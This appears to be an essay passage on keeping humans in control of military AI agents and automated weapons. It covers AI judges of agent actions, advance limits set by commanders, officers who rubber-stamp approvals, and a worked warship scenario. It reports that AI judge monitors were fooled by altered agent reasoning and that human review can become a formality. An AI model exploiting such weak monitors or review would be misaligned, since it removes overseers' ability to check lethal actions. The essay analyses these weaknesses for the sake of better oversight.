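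A second AI model could read the whole sequence and judge combinations that nobody foresaw, but the evidence for this approach is discouraging. Richard and colleagues cite an expert-labelled benchmark on which no such judge did well across all types of task. In another study, altering an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues conclude that these judges are better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

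People therefore still have to review the sequence before its first irreversible step. The approval screen should show them how the agent reached that step, not only the last command.

### Deciding before the fighting starts

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue in *Synthesized Command & Control*, published by Breaking Defense, that a person who reviews only the last step may have little choice left, because algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. They propose building the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as limits and priorities that shape every automated decision.

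The model treats an agent's behaviour like a sound, with low frequencies for things that change slowly, such as the mission's aims, and high frequencies for quick reactions. A weighting function increases or reduces each part according to the risk. So far this is a metaphor written in mathematical notation. The paper does not explain how an order such as "stay away from the fishing fleet" becomes a weight on a frequency, and it reports no trial.

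A month earlier, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) described a version of the same model that requires human checkpoints when a conflict reaches set levels of escalation. Early decisions can therefore supplement late ones without replacing them.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in another article for the Modern War Institute. He considers a last-minute override the least reliable safeguard in combat, because the person is tired, stressed and short of time. His example is a white van that might carry civilians or explosives. Soldiers judge it by its movements, timing and distance from known threats. He argues that if those clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, designers can put them into a model. In his view, policy should set how many missed threats to accept for each civilian at risk, so that nobody has to decide this alone under fire.

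Critics object that combat is too varied for any model to learn. Santoro replies that a hurried person would probably also fail in a situation too new for a well-trained model. That holds if the operator has, in his words, "no more information than the system itself possesses". But operators sometimes know something the system does not, or can call someone who does. An operator who is no better than the system at classifying a van can still wait for it to move on.

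The right balance also changes with the conditions. Patriot's automatic operation suited a mass missile attack but not Iraq in 2003, where friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered missiles. Commanders could prepare and rehearse several settings. A person would still have to decide which one suits the conditions, but there could be hours to make that choice.

Santoro wants operators to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of questioning individual shots. This suits a jammer or a network agent, which produces thousands of results to compare, but it suits missile defence badly because it involves far fewer shots. If 5% of a battery's shots were wrong, there would be a 57% chance that eleven shots, the number the Patriots fired in 2003, would include no mistake to alert anyone.

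Limits made in peacetime need to be precise enough to enforce and strong enough to last. Richard and colleagues compare these limits with those for automated cars, which developers can test in specified weather, on specified roads and at specified speeds. Such a list of conditions is hard to write for war, partly because the enemy looks for whatever it leaves out.

Limits have a poor record of lasting. Israel loosened its rules within hours of the 7 October 2023 attack, and a daily cap on the number of civilians put at risk lasted two days. Software could require a second officer, from outside the unit, to confirm any change, and could record both names and restore the old limit after 24 hours. This would prevent a tired crew from quietly changing a setting. A government that has decided to accept more deaths could still loosen the limit, but there would be a record of who decided.

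### The case against human approval

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, doubt that human approval can continue during intense fighting. They expect more sensors and autonomous weapons to require faster and more complex decisions, which will make people the bottleneck. Each delay makes the next recommendation more out of date. Officers seldom give up, so in a crisis, when everyone else is too busy to help, they will improvise.

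Officers might approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each contains, accept whatever the machine proposes, or change the settings without permission so that the screen shows less detail or the AI handles more cases alone. In each case the force would still claim to have a human in the loop, but the weapons would in practice be operating autonomously, without the testing and safeguards that an openly autonomous system would get.

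Hill and Gerras also question whether human involvement makes force more humane. In one experiment, people saw job applicants as less human when told that an algorithm had selected them. If the same happens with targets, a reviewer may care less about the people a machine selects. An AI designed to weigh the risk to human life might choose more carefully than a person using an AI without that design. Nobody has shown this in war, and hiring is very different from targeting.

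Hill and Gerras's account of improvisation is convincing, because officers in Gaza described much of the same behavior. It is weaker evidence that combat moves too fast for people, because those officers were mostly reviewing men who were at home, at a pace their superiors had set. Hill and Gerras compare operators to two women in a television comedy who wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt gets too fast, the women hide chocolates in their clothes, and their supervisor, seeing none unwrapped, orders more speed. She could have slowed the belt if she had known they were falling behind. Richard and colleagues suggest recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why, which would give a commander some warning that review had become a formality.

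### When speed is a choice

Reichel and colleagues distinguish speed, the amount of work done in a given time, from pace, how that speed varies. An agent can work quickly for most of a task and stop before the few decisions that matter. A military staff could likewise let agents search images all night, then spend an hour reviewing each strike in the morning. The staff would still save time, even though the last step stayed slow.

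The Cipher Brief article, which expresses concern that rivals will take people out of the loop, accepts part of this. A reviewer who cannot verify anything adds delay but not safety. The article proposes either making the review real, by slowing the system or narrowing its task, or admitting that the system is autonomous and designing its controls accordingly.

The choice is open when a force is attacking a fixed target, as the United States was in Minab, but it mostly disappears once a missile is in the air. Even then, earlier choices affect how much time remains. If a patrol aircraft can report launches from the coast, a ship that stays 20 km further out gains 67 seconds against a missile flying at 300 m/s, but it can't reach as far inland.

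### One ship, three threats

Suppose a warship detects a missile 25 km away at 300 m/s. As in the first worked example, that leaves about 58 seconds for review. An unidentified boat is 4 km away and approaching at 20 m/s, and the captain wants to stop it before it comes within 1 km, which leaves 150 seconds. Meanwhile an intruder has entered the ship's maintenance network. One officer is on watch, and the ship's agents make seven proposals at once:

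- launch decoys against the missile
- fire an interceptor
- warn the boat by radio
- point a camera at the boat
- fire the ship's gun at the boat
- cut the intruder's connection
- patch and restart the fire-control computer.

If the officer has to approve everything, at 20 seconds each, she finishes after 140 seconds. The interceptor must be first or second in her queue, because a third decision would come too late, at 60 seconds. The four proposals differ in how they treat the threats.

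| Proposal | Missile | Boat | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second minimum | Does not apply | Applies to the gun, but she has far longer | Does not apply |
| Hold, then abort | Lets the missile through if she is busy | Keeps the gun silent unless she approves | Blocks the restart, but leaves the flaw open |
| Sorting by reversibility | Makes the interceptor wait | Warning and camera go ahead, and the gun waits | The connection can be cut at once |
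| Early decisions | Captain permits interception in advance | Crew has rehearsed warnings and distances | Captain bans restarts during an attack |

Sorting actions by whether they can be undone should allow the warning, the camera and the cut connection immediately. The rule handles decoys poorly, because they can't be put back in the launcher but are unlikely to hurt anyone. It makes more sense to ask first how much harm a mistaken action could do, and then whether the crew could repair it.

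The captain's advance permission covers the interceptor, and the ban rules out the restart. The permission has to be narrow, for instance limited to fast objects flying towards the ship just above the sea. It must also exclude the route friendly aircraft use to return, or the ship could shoot one down, as the *Gettysburg* did.

Even a narrow permission is risky, because an intruder inside the ship's network might create a false missile on the screen. The check could require agreement between two sensors that do not share a network, such as a radar and an infrared camera. If they disagree, the decision returns to the officer, who has most of her 58 seconds left. Against a missile travelling at 900 m/s, she would have about 3 seconds, so the captain would have to decide beforehand whether the system fires or holds when the sensors disagree.

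That leaves the officer free to deal with the boat, where her judgment matters most. The boat could be carrying a fishing crew with a broken radio or an attacker with explosives, and the camera may show which. If the missile defence allows it, she can also gain time by turning the ship away and running at 15 m/s. The boat then closes at only 5 m/s, so she has about ten minutes instead of 150 seconds.
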